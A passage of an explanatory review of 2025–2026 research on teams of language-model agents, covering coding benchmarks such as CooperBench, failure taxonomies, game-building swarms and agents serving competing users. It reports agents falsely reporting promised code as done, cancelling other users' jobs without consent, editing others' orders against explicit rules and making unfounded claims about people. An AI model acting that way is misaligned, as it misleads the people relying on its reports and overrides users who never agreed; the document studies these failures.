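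Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) covers stronger models in a setup closer to commercial products, where an orchestrator can create subagents for a coding task. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked alone and in teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, for Sol at medium effort. Letting one agent reason for longer is often a serious alternative to using a team.

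### More copies of the same model

Identical agents that receive the same information have no extra knowledge to share. They can still gain from making several attempts, but they don't need to talk to do so. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies to separate the effect of multiple attempts from that of communication. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. A simple majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before the debate, reached 74.7%. The vote was thus about 3 points more accurate than the debate and required less computation.

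Of 123 cases in which a team beat a single answer, 53 showed no gain against a baseline that took several samples. Against baselines with several samples or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Most of these tests had questions with short answers, where it is easier to take a majority vote than on tasks where each sample is a different computer program.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of one to eight agents, all copies of one model but with different personalities and areas of expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the final answer. With small versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, accuracy only fell as the group grew. With the large versions, it often rose and then fell. On logic and algebra, the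 large Llama model scored up to 27 points lower with eight agents than with one.

Larger groups also produce longer chats, and length alone might confuse a model. Li and colleagues therefore added neutral filler to keep the total length the same for every group size. The large Qwen model's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. In a debate format with the large Llama model, accuracy on the same subject was 75% with four or five agents and 50% with six.

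The filler test makes length an unlikely cause, so the content of the other agents' messages is the leading explanation. The exact team size at which accuracy peaks is much less certain. Each subject had 17 questions, asked three times, so the fall from 72.5% to 64.7% is a difference of four answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also claim the rise and fall only for teams that match the single agent at two or more sizes, so the rise is partly true by definition. The evidence supports being wary of large chats among identical agents, but not a universal best number such as four.

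### Searching a large space

Teams are more likely to outperform a single agent when the work is a search and one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's success. In the August 2026 experiment that Anderson cites, Anthropic compared two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the core code. A separate agent decided which of the team's findings were new and valid.

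The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens in total, but only about a third as many per flaw found. Roughly half of their findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents had been told to search, so a fairer comparison would leave those out.

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
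|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| All findings | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per finding | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Findings in core directories | About 133 | 21 |
| Tokens per core finding | About 203,000 | About 310,000 |

The headline advantage of nearly 13 to 1 shrinks to 3 to 1 per token, and to about 1.5 to 1 per token in the core directories. Anthropic calls the last two figures comparable, which is reasonable, since a count of 21 could easily have been 15 or 28 by chance. The last row also somewhat understates the team's efficiency, because it divides the core findings by all the tokens the agents used, including those used outside the core directories.

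The team and the independent agents found only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic concludes that the methods complement each other. But the team added more to the combined results. It found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, while they found fewer than a tenth of its core findings. Much of the team's overall advantage came from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have gained the same advantage, and without that comparison it is unclear how much the forum contributed.

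### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known success of an agent team is in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents settled one of the field's most famous open questions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had asked for some 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The agents proved that it can by showing that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unbounded speed in finite time under a smooth external force. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

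The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than Astra. They worked in groups and could message only agents in their own group. OpenAI gave some groups the versions of the problem that require a proof of smoothness and others the versions that require a counterexample. A team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group received this kind of guidance.

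Work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Across 10,000 agents, that averages about 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the effort went into the agents' own work between messages. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a combined 100 years or so. The run shows that agents can divide this much work on a single problem and still produce one correct result within days. Kim and colleagues' warning of a hard ceiling beyond three or four agents applied to teams sharing a few thousand tokens.

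The run can't show that coordination was necessary. If a single agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents would find it without exchanging any messages, and Lean could pick out the correct proof. The new model, the human guidance and earlier mathematics may each have mattered more than the messages. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the solution relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

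Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. In its account, OpenAI reports no comparison run at that cost with one agent or with thousands of agents that could not exchange messages.

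## Why do agents with a shared goal fail to work together?

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could mostly pursue their own ideas, and one correct proof was enough. When a team builds something together, all the parts have to fit. Researchers often test this kind of teamwork with software, because two changes that work separately can break each other, and a computer can check whether they do.

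### One function, two agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents one small feature each to add to the same codebase. One task uses Jinja, a text-template library whose "groupby" filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. By default they should count as the same. The second had to add `reverse`, which lists the groups in descending order. The two features are compatible, but both agents have to change the place where the function lists its options.

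Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and saw only its own assignment. They could message each other at any time but could not open each other's files. Afterwards, the researchers merged the two patches (sets of changes) and ran the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeded only if every test passed.

The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed on which lines each would edit and where the new options would go. To avoid a clash, the second agent included both options in its patch, but it reported the default for `case_sensitive` as True instead of False. Neither agent caught the mistake, and the task failed, though one message with the correct default could have prevented this.

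Khatua and colleagues describe this as succeeding at spatial coordination (agreeing where to edit) but failing at semantic coordination (agreeing what the code should do).

### How much did pairs lose?

CooperBench has 652 such tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. For every pool of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, to show that the features can coexist. In the solo baseline, one agent gets both features.

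The headline result from January 2026 is that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the solo rate. The counts in the appendix are slightly better for the pairs:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents | Share of solo score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
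| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

MiniMax-M2 was a much better programmer than either Qwen model but lost the most from working in a pair. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams, by contrast, usually gain from extra members, but they report no test of human pairs on the same tasks.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature, some of this fall would happen even without coordination problems, because more features would have to work. But the actual fall was steeper than that would explain, since a success rate of 83% per feature would give 69% for two features, 57% for three and 47% for four.

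Many of the failures had little to do with teamwork. GPT-5 pairs failed 469 tasks, but a single GPT-5 agent failed 337, so splitting the work added a net 132 failures, or 28% of the pairs' total. Many of the other tasks were too hard for the model or were faulty.

### Why didn't messages help?

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and reduced conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs produced working code on 20.4% of tasks when they could send messages and 13.9% when they could not. But CooperBench then runs two automatic repairs on conflicts, first keeping both versions of the disputed lines and then using a small language model. After these repairs, GPT-5 pairs reached 27.9% with or without messages. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final rate was 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without.

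The messages mainly reduced conflicts, which the benchmark could also repair automatically. They would have been more useful in a project without automatic repair. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not, and the pattern held at nearly every difficulty level.

To find out what remained, the researchers read 50 transcripts of failed pairs and assigned each one a main cause:

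- **Wrong expectations (42%):** One agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%):** An agent did not do what it had promised. In one case, it promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code had no such check.
- **Poor communication (26%):** In one example, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

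The order of these causes is uncertain because the first two differ by only five transcripts. The shares describe how coordination broke down in these transcripts. Although they add up to 100%, fixing all three problems would not necessarily have made every task succeed, because a single agent also failed many of them.

The setup made promises hard to check because the agents had to rely on what their partner told them, while human developers can usually look at a colleague's branch. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training makes it harder for agents to trust these promises because models learn to be wary of claims they cannot verify.

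*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports a later experiment that separates programming skill from coordination more cleanly. Its results for Claude Opus 4.8 cover 50 pairs of tasks that the paper classes as contradictory, so they are probably harder to reconcile than those in CooperBench. Agents that worked in parallel received the tests that would decide their score. Each agent's patch passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the merged patch passed only 38% of the time. In an ideal reference condition with the same tests, the combined patch passed 98% of the time. Since each agent could do its own part, almost all of the 60-point difference must come from how the agents' work fitted together.

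### Later scores on CooperBench

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released several better models, but the coordination gap persisted for at least one more generation. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent alone solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using their own system, Relic, solved 28. Relic's two-task lead over the single agent could be luck, but its improvement over the ordinary pair is large.

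Relic lets agents propose rules after repeated problems and then builds the approved rules into the harness. For example, if one agent's changes to an interface keep breaking another's code, the team can adopt a rule that such changes need a review and up-to-date tests. The harness then assigns the reviewer and can hold back a change that lacks the required evidence, which a promise in a chat cannot do.

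Du and colleagues also tested whether this enforcement matters by giving existing rules to new agents that had not helped make them. The agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks with no inherited rules, 34.6% when the agents had the rules as text to read, and 41.2% when the harness enforced the same rules. Most of the gain came from knowing the rules, and enforcement added the rest.

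On the full benchmark, Relic scored 79.1%, compared with 59.1% for previously released results from peers. These scores leave out 183 of the 652 tasks, which Du and colleagues judged to be broken, so they can't be compared directly with the scores from January. If GPT-5 had failed all 183 of those tasks in both conditions, it would have scored 67% alone and 39% in a pair on the rest. Its score in a pair would still be 42% lower than its solo score, so broken tasks don't explain the original gap. With those tasks removed, coordination could account for up to 46% of the failures, instead of 28%.

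### The first catalogue of team failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave the first systematic account of why agent teams fail, a year before CooperBench. It introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six experts developed the categories from transcripts of seven published team systems on more than 200 tasks. They refined the definitions until people who labelled the same transcripts separately agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then applied the definitions on a larger scale, and the collection grew to 1,642 transcripts.

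MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the shares below from an early version, and they changed somewhat as the collection grew.

| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, withholding information | 36.9% |
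| Checking the work | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result | 21.3% |

A team's failures don't always come from how its agents work together, because an agent working alone can also disobey instructions or approve a wrong result. Even by MAST's own labels, most of the failures were not misalignment between agents.

Other researchers have since used MAST as a common vocabulary. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), for instance, merged its categories into a wider account of agent failures based on 27 papers. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to three newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Poor checking was the failure mode that best separated the two. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents wrongly approved a bad result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. An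 error that appears in half of successful runs is often harmless or corrected later, so the label alone does not show that the error made a run fail.

In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to turn real failures from the misalignment category into test questions about what a partner knew and how the agent should have responded. They first excluded 258 transcripts in which the "partner" was only a program that ran the agent's code. Of the 242 transcripts they coded, only 39 gave a clear question. Misunderstanding a partner's knowledge or intentions may therefore explain only a small part of what MAST calls misalignment, at least in these older systems, which ran on models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama.

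MAST's transcripts came from agents that shared a workspace, so it fits some other teams less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate taxonomy for agents with private information. Three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise among these agents because each has its own context. The new taxonomy adds others, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

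### Eighty agents build a game

CooperBench tests one merge between two agents. Anthropic studied larger groups over thousands of decisions, giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code.

Anthropic measured two things. The merged share is the fraction of pull requests that had become part of the main code by the end. Code sharing measures how far an agent works on files that others also write. For each file, it takes the proportion written by other agents, then averages over all files, with more weight on files where the agent wrote more itself:

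code sharing = sum of (own share × others' share) / sum of own shares

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent that wrote 10% of each of two files would score 0.9. A score of zero means the agent never touched a file that anyone else worked on.

| Model | Merged share | Code sharing (median agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Low, and fell steeply in larger swarms | Worked in the same files, but often in conflict |
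| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | High | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | High | Higher, though still modest |

In swarms of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged into the main code. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but each agent worked mostly in its own files.

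A high merged share doesn't necessarily show teamwork, because agents can easily get one by avoiding joint work. Two pull requests can only conflict if they touch the same code, so 80 agents that each wrote a separate file could merge everything, even if the files didn't work together as a game. Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 had similar merged shares, but Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents regularly changed each other's files and still got most of their work merged.

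Low code sharing isn't always a fault, however. Human teams also divide code among owners to avoid conflicts. We can't tell from the finished games which approach works better, because none ran at human speed and all had interfaces that were very hard to understand. Anthropic blames these flaws on the models' poor taste in games, so even perfect coordination might not have produced a good one.

Anthropic also tried three prompts for organising the swarms. The basic prompt told agents to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Anthropic doesn't explain why, and its published figures are averages across the three prompts.

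A likely reason is that roles and assignments only settle who does what, which the agents could already arrange on their forum. Agents can't learn from a job title what has changed in the code since they last looked, and having a title doesn't make them resolve conflicts. The orchestrators that limited errors in Kim and colleagues' scaling study also checked their subagents' output. Relic's results similarly suggest that teams perform better when a harness enforces the rules than when the same rules are only written in a prompt.

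### Coordination or ordinary skill?

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Alem, a survival game designed to score coordination separately from other skills. Teams of three explore, gather materials, craft tools and fight. Some achievements need only ordinary play, while others need several agents to act on the same target at the same moment, or one agent to finish what another has started within a short time. The game changes these requirements in every episode, so agents can't rely on a memorised routine.

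Across 13 models, teams averaged about 6% of the achievable total. That sounds close to complete failure, but nobody came near 100%. The scores on the hardest setting put it in proportion:

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Average of 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
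| Game-playing programs after a billion training steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three humans, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro at ordinary tasks but scored less than a quarter as high on coordination. Gemini scored close to the humans on coordination and trailed them mainly on ordinary tasks. The human figures are rough because they come from a single two-hour session in which three of the researchers completed only 455 of the 10,000 possible steps. The study included no Claude models, and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 now have stronger successors.

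A lack of basic skill was probably the first obstacle for the weaker models. The average total stayed at about 6% on the easy, medium and hard settings, even though these require different amounts of coordination. Most teams never got beyond the basic achievements. The hardest coordination tasks also test spatial skill, since agents have to find the same target, walk to suitable positions and act in the same step. Gemini earned only 18% of the available reward on the strictest of these tasks, and the next-best models earned 9%. Handovers were easier because the second agent had some time to respond. On construction, where agents have to gather materials and then build together at one site, Gemini reached 7% and no other model exceeded 2%.

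Messages mattered far more in Alem than in CooperBench. Without them, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%, but their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. This is good evidence that the coordination score measures something other than general skill. Agents in Alem need to agree on a target and when to act, which they can do in a short message, and no automatic repair can make up for acting at the wrong time.

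Most of these tests used self-play, in which a model works with copies of itself. Tessera and colleagues formed six teams that each mixed different models. All six scored lower on coordination than the same models had averaged in self-play, with a mean drop of 3.3 points, though five of the six scored higher on ordinary tasks. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but the result supports the earlier concern about self-play.

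Shu, Zhang and colleagues tried to take spatial skill out of the test in *AgentWorld* (September 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. A single command handles all the walking and fighting needed to attack a monster, so agents can concentrate on what to do and with whom. In one task, a lumberjack has to supply logs to a woodworker, who makes sticks for a wizard's staff.

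The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 52% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These are smaller or older models, so the scores don't show what the best agents of 2026 could do. Close coordination tasks were the hardest, with an average success rate of 12%, followed by construction at 20%. These two categories were the rarest, so their averages come from few tasks, but construction was also among the hardest parts of Alem. Trading was difficult too, with success rates between 8% and 46% depending on the model. Every model passed at least half of the survival tasks.

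Shu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash in other arrangements. One agent with all the roles and items solved 28.6% of tasks, a team without messages solved 22.9%, and a team directed by one agent that could see every message solved 60%. These results presumably come from the 35-task subset used elsewhere in the paper, since success rates on 100 tasks would be whole percentages. The normal team solved 54.3% of that subset. If so, the team with a coordinator solved only two more tasks than the normal team and left 14 of the 35 unsolved.

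In the paper, fewer than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success, even for the best model. This average counts every action in a failed task as wasted. In the tasks that Gemini completed, about 61% of actions contributed.

The agents' messages contained the same kind of mistake that Khatua and colleagues found in programming. Of 61 errors in Gemini's messages, 23 involved outdated or redundant content, such as asking a wizard about sticks for a staff the wizard had already made. Other failures came from missing knowledge. When Shu and colleagues removed the documents that explained recipes, monsters and resource locations, success fell from 54.3% to 29.4%, nearly as low as when the agents could not talk at all.

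## What happens when each agent serves a different user?

Agents that serve different users don't share a goal the way agents building one program do. Even if each agent does what its own user would want, the group can still end up with very little, because one user's gain often uses up something the others need.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a small example. Five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 units. When they ask for more than that in total, the server slows down for everyone:

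units received = units requested × (capacity / total requested)²

If each agent asks for 4 units, each gets 4. If each asks for 8, the total is 40, and each gets 8 × (20 / 40)² = 2. But if only one agent raises its request from 4 to 8, it gets about 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8. Every agent therefore has a reason to ask for more, although all five get less if they all do.

Anthropic saw a similar collapse when agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

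The most thorough study of the problem is *Worse Together*, from autumn 2026. Paliskara and colleagues wrote 77 scenarios in four environments, in which users' requests compete for something but a sensible compromise is possible. Seventy-four of the scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench. The study compared a coordinator with teams of agents that could message each other and teams that could not. It tested five models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every environment.

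### One token budget for everyone

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a token budget for jobs that run overnight. In one scenario, Nadia needs test results for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, Omar has routine checks, and Rosa says her job can wait until Friday. Their 92 jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. A sensible plan would be to finish all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, using 99 million tokens, and drop the rest.

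Each agent gets only its own user's request, but a dashboard shows everyone's jobs. The jobs start automatically, so even an agent that does nothing uses up the token budget. If no jobs were stopped, the tokens would run out after about five hours with nearly every job only a third done, and unfinished jobs score nothing.

Opus 5 teams with messages reached 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator. Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. Its teams reached 12% with messages and 2% without, while a coordinator reached 32%. The coordinator beat the team in all 22 scenarios with usable Opus 5 results, and in 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios for each of the other models. These counts barely changed when the researchers changed the jobs' values but kept their order of priority.

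The coordinator had an advantage because its opening message described all the users' jobs side by side, while agents in a team had to ask each other how much a job mattered. This is a drawback of having separate agents, but it means the gap between the coordinator and the teams reflects missing information as well as poor negotiation.

In larger teams, most agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took at least one action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. The teams of sixteen therefore averaged fewer than two active agents, while the teams of four averaged between two and three. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of active agents dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also wasted more tokens on jobs that never finished, and this was the factor most strongly associated with their lower scores. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not be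 the only cause.

The models also differed in how they treated other users' jobs. The rules let any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

Opus 5 spread the results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models, as measured by the Jain index. That alone doesn't show that it behaved best, because runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference. Some jobs had to be removed, and an agent that won't touch other users' jobs depends on the other agents to respond, but in large teams they mostly didn't. A group score can therefore reward agents for overriding users who never agreed.

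### A merge queue, a clinic and a dinner order

The merge queue is a software version of the same problem. Four users each want a fix included before a release, but the machines that test the code can't handle all four in time. Teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators delivered 92% and 93%. When a team merged two fixes, the more valuable one went first in only 19% to 49% of cases, compared with 50% for a random order. Coordinators merged the more valuable fix first in 97% to 100% of cases.

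In the clinic, patients with urgent needs phone throughout a morning when the calendar is already full. An agent has to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient before a deadline and find the displaced patient a new time. Each caller has a separate agent, so teams have 17 to 52 members.

Paliskara and colleagues ran every scenario in two versions. In one, each patient gives all the relevant facts in a single call, and in the other, the facts are spread over several calls. One patient, Dennis, takes a blood thinner and has just started an antibiotic that can interact with it, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the spread-out version, Dennis only asks to move next week's test. His daughter mentions the antibiotic more than an hour later, to a different agent, in a call about her own inhaler.

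| Model | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, facts scattered | Coordinator, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between team and coordinator grew from 4 points to 36 when the facts were scattered, so its main difficulty was getting information to the right agent. Opus 5 teams did about equally badly whether or not the facts were scattered. For 80% of the patients they missed in the scattered version, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients on a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment.

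The comparison slightly favors the coordinator, because the researchers screened the scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. This screening can't explain a 36-point gap for another model.

Silent teams did at least as well as talking teams for four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with messages on the same runs. With Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Only GPT-5.6 Terra did better with messages, by 3.2 points. Silent agents could still read each other's notes on patients and see the shared calendar, so they had another way to share facts. In this harness, sending a message also ended the sender's turn, so an agent that consulted a colleague before booking had to wait while others acted. This may be why messages lowered success rates here.

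In the fourth environment, which is closer to everyday life, groups of 4 to 16 people have their assistants order dinner together, reserve a restaurant or book a trip. One person in each group has a request that affects the others. Darius, for example, has coeliac disease and wants two cheap gluten-free side dishes, so that the others can eat well within a $92 limit. The full order that meets his request costs $91.90.

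Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 44% of runs, compared with 88% for the coordinator. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 37% and 75%. Silent teams rarely honoured it. When a team with messages placed an order, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed it. But a new message only entered that agent's context at the start of its next turn, and by then the agent had often paid. Depending on the model, the request was in context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of these runs.

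The agents also changed other people's orders in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, for instance by removing a dish someone had asked for. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person, according to an Opus 5 judge. The researchers did not check the judge against human raters. They found no proof that either behavior caused the low scores.

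### How much did the remedies help?

Paliskara and colleagues tried to fix the Claude teams, with very uneven results. The table shows the two models' scores before and after three of the fixes. The coordinators received none of them.

| Remedy | Model | Team before | Team after | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: explicit booking rules | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 95.3% | 84.3% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
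| Merge queue: a lead, a fixed order and an instruction to drop the last fix | Opus 5 | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Group orders: house rules | Opus 5 | 44% | 58% | 88% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 37% | 61% | 75% |

The clinic rules told agents not to put off an urgent patient with advice or a later date, to act on facts they heard from another caller, and to book before doing anything else. Every combination tested included the first rule, and each brought Opus 5 to about 94% or 95%. Sonnet 5 also needed the rule about other callers, and reached only 82.9% without it.

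For the shared token budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. This raised scores by 13 to 57 points at every team size, whether the lead controlled all the jobs or could only give advice. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The comparison isn't quite fair, because every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. Technical errors also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs with some of the leads.

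In the hardest merge-queue scenario, appointing a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 score from 65% to 38% and the Sonnet 5 score from 55% to 44%. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority reached 97% without a lead. That result shows the value of a shared ranking, but telling the agents the ranking also gave them the answer they were supposed to work out. These last tests had about five runs per scenario, so small differences between remedies mean little.

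Changes to the software were the best remedies for group orders. The researchers repeated runs in which the team had ignored the request. With no changes, Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of the reruns, so the outcome of a single run depends a lot on chance. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference (47.4%). Blocking checkout while the agent had unread messages raised the rate to 73.1%. The same change raised Sonnet 5's rate from 30.3% to 62.3%.

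### Is the fault in the model or in its instructions?

The clinic results suggest that much of the deficit comes from the instructions. The same Opus 5 agents went from 70.5% to 95.3% with a page of rules and no new tools, so they already had the capability but didn't tend to put the urgent patient first unless explicitly told to. The result doesn't show that teams are better than coordinators when both have good instructions, because the coordinator might also have improved with the rules.

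But instructions don't fully explain the agents' behavior. In the group orders, the house rules prohibited agents from changing someone else's items without asking. With the rules in context, Opus 5 agents made harmful changes to orders in 73% of runs, the same as without them, and Sonnet 5 agents did so in 58%, down from 74%. More than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent, so the agents that made them broke the rule.

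Models can also respond to the same instruction in opposite ways. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, telling agents to drop the last fix, in addition to giving them the order, raised Sonnet 5's result from 67% to 95% but lowered Opus 5's from 97% to 83%. Under the same shared-budget rules, GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs several times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

An agent can't take account of a request that its harness hasn't delivered yet, so the unread messages are not the fault of the model or its instructions.

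A company that deploys agents would probably see smaller gains than these, because Paliskara and colleagues wrote their rules after studying the failures and then tested them on the same scenarios. Someone setting up a clinic's booking system would have to guess in advance which rules the agents need. When agents belong to different organisations, there may also be nobody who can give them all the same rules or put one in charge.

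### When a coordinator is not an option

A coordinator has weaknesses too. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as the single assistant of several simulated users. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9 out of 100 for deciding whose instructions to follow when authority was clear. They were worse at keeping secrets while remaining useful. Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. Both found a meeting time that suited everyone in fewer than 70% of cases.

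Users may also refuse to show everything to one agent. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with five assistants, each managing one person's private calendar. They must schedule five meetings, each with three participants, and move as few existing appointments as possible. For comparison, a conventional program with access to all the calendars computes the best solution.

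The assistants usually agreed on a time, with success rates between 77% and 93%, but they differed widely in how much they disrupted their users' schedules. When some appointments were harder to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both scheduled about 77% of their meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini caused its users about six times as much avoidable disruption (1.49 points per game, compared with 0.24) and sent slightly more messages. The teams mixed different models, so each model's score also depends on its teammates.

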